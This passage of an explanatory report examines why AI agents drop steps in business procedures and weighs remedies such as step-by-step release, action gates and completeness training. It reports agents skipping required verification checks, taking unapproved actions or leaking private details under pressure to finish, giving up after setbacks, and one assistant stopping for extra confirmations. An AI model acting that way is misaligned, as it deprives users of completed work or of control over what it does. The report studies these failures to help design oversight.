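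The argument is sound for jobs with a known structure. However, a loop guarantees only that each summary gets written, not that it is good. No model can guarantee the order of steps, but a department that needs 99% reliability may not need a guarantee. Qi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.8% on a set of computer tasks when code ran the loop, compared with 72.1% for the same model on the public leaderboard. The two results come from different software, so they don't isolate the effect of the loop. Qi and colleagues also concede that open-ended work, such as research without fixed stages, may go better when the model is in control.

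A larger experiment tested this idea on SOP-Bench. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four open-weight models the same written procedures in two ways. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time and waited for the model to report that step complete. The experiment covered 13 procedures and 15,475 runs. "Followed the procedure" in this table means that the model called at least half of the tools it was expected to call:

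| Model | Followed the procedure, all at once | Followed the procedure, one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

The share of runs that reached a correct answer without following the procedure fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% to 0.2% or 0.3%. These runs had been concentrated in a procedure for checking business customers, where 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came without the required checks. An auditor would care about these cases even though the answers were right.

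However, half of the expected tools is a very low bar for measuring dropped steps. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, GLM 5 fell from 87% with the whole procedure to 84% with one step at a time, and Kimi K2.5 fell from 89% to 83%. They caution that SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each case needs, so these figures depend on how one guesses them. The experiment shows that releasing one step at a time stops models from skipping most of a procedure, but not that it makes strong models drop fewer single steps. The server also accepted the model's report that a step was complete. A supplier system should instead check for evidence, such as an entry in the phone log, before it releases the next step.

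The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A model that sees only the current step can't look ahead, and accuracy fell by 22 points on a video procedure with many branches and by 14 points on the harder referral procedure. The model also can't compensate for a mistake in the written procedure. In pilot runs of a customer-service procedure, the order of two conditions made models escalate cases that were already resolved, and swapping the conditions removed most of the loss. Running a job this way cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. The method suits a fixed checklist much better than work in which each result changes the plan.

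### The agent gives up when a job gets hard

An agent may also stop because something went wrong, for example when the supplier's phone goes to voicemail. The sign of this is that the run ends soon after a setback, although the agent still had time and other options. Telling the agent never to give up is risky, because pressure to finish led agents to break more rules in Unfinished-Bench. A tester therefore has to measure persistence and unauthorized actions together.

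Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, did this for personal assistants. They work at Wajo, which sells an assistant called Fo, so they were testing their own product on their own test. In a simulated world of businesses and people, each assistant attempted 104 errands with built-in difficulties, such as a vendor who never replies. It also attempted 60 tasks with a trap, such as a user who seems to want an email sent but hasn't approved it. Each task had three runs. The violations in the table include unapproved messages and commitments, leaked private details and claims without a source:

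| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 75% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% |

The guardrails are checks that run before an action takes effect. In this test, they raised the share of trap runs without a violation by six points and left the completion rate about the same, so the added safety didn't make Fo less persistent. Most of the higher completion rate came from the rest of Fo's software. For example, when a user postponed a decision until after the weekend, Fo put the decision on a task list and scheduled its own check before the deadline.

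The base models had the same tools as Fo, but the study doesn't show which part of Fo's software made the difference, because it tested everything except the guardrails as a single package. It also doesn't prove that giving up was the cause, since an errand can fail through an ordinary mistake. Fo's seven-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on errands could be due to chance. Given who ran the test, its design is more useful to a buyer than its ranking.

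Fo's caution also takes up more of the user's time. In control tasks where the user approved the action, the simulated user had to reply 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the base models. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a shorter article about the study, reports that only 6% of Fo's runs ended in a mistake, and that Fo more often fell short because it had stopped to confirm details. The study counts these stops as failures, but the department might want them in the supplier job.

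### Training didn't reward completeness

None of these remedies changes the model itself. A model may also drop requirements because its training rewarded replies that looked good overall, even when they missed some requirements. If so, it would drop them across many kinds of task, even when the prompt is short and its instructions don't conflict.

Surge AI trained a small Qwen model using a judge model's scores of its replies, and the results give this explanation some support. Before training, the model ignored the hardest limits when it assigned more than 30 children to groups at a summer camp. Afterwards, it dealt with those limits first. On new prompts like those in ComplexConstraints, the trained model met 73.4% of the criteria, compared with 73.9% for a Qwen model about 60 times its size.

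The gains carried over to conversations, although every training prompt was a single request. The model's score rose from 23.6% to 45.7% on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model keeps to earlier instructions. On AdvancedIF, a test Surge AI helped Meta build, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 28% to 37%.

These results show that training for completeness works on a small model. They don't show that larger models drop steps because they lack this training. Surge AI doesn't report a comparison with the same amount of training on other data. The experiment also didn't include agents that use tools. Most companies couldn't use this remedy anyway, because they can't retrain a commercial model.

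### Choosing remedies for the supplier job

| Cause | Sign | Remedy | Cost | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements interfere | One fails only when another is present | Remove conflicts; rewrite the list for weak models | One model call per list; little use for strong models | Experiment |
| The agent loses track | It repeats steps or treats unfinished ones as done | Software tracks the steps and tells the agent which is due | Extra model calls; wrong tracking causes new omissions | Experiment, mostly on repeated steps |
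| Compaction removes a rule | The rule is missing from the summary | Keep rules in the system prompt or a separate list | Small; somebody has to remove outdated rules | Experiment |
| A request outweighs a rule | The agent reads the rule, then breaks it | A gate on the action | Writing and testing gates; some jobs get stuck | Partly experiment |
| The model chooses the next step badly | It skips items or changes the order between runs | Code runs the workflow | Two to three times the price for step-by-step release; less flexibility | Inferred, with some support from experiment |
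| The agent gives up | The run ends soon after a setback | Planned retries and a permitted way to stop | More time and more questions | Inferred |
| Training didn't reward completeness | Omissions across many tasks | Further training, or another model | High, and often impossible | Inferred |

If the agent skips the phone call for six of 300 test suppliers, the department should first read the traces of those six runs. If the summary before each omission lacks the rule about the call, the department can move the rule to the system prompt and repeat the test with equally long histories. If the agent called once, reached voicemail and moved on, moving the rule won't help. The instructions should instead say when to call again, and that the agent may leave the supplier on hold and report it.

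The department can protect the most important steps without being certain why steps are dropped. Ordinary code can run the parts of the job that never vary. It can search for duplicates, compare the order with the $5,000 limit and wait for finance before it creates the record. The model can read the tax form, judge whether a similar name in the database is the same company, talk to the supplier and write the email. A new supplier stays blocked for payment until a gate finds a record of an answered call to a number that the department obtained independently of the form. The gate should also accept a waiver from someone with authority over the procedure.

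If the model acted alone, the department would need thousands of clean runs to show that the model silently misses few enough calls. But the gate is a short program that always gives the same answer for the same input, so a few dozen cases can cover its branches, including a wrong number, an unanswered call and an invalid waiver. The gate can't verify that the supplier confirmed the account number during the call, so a person or an LLM judge still has to check the transcript before the department releases the first payment.
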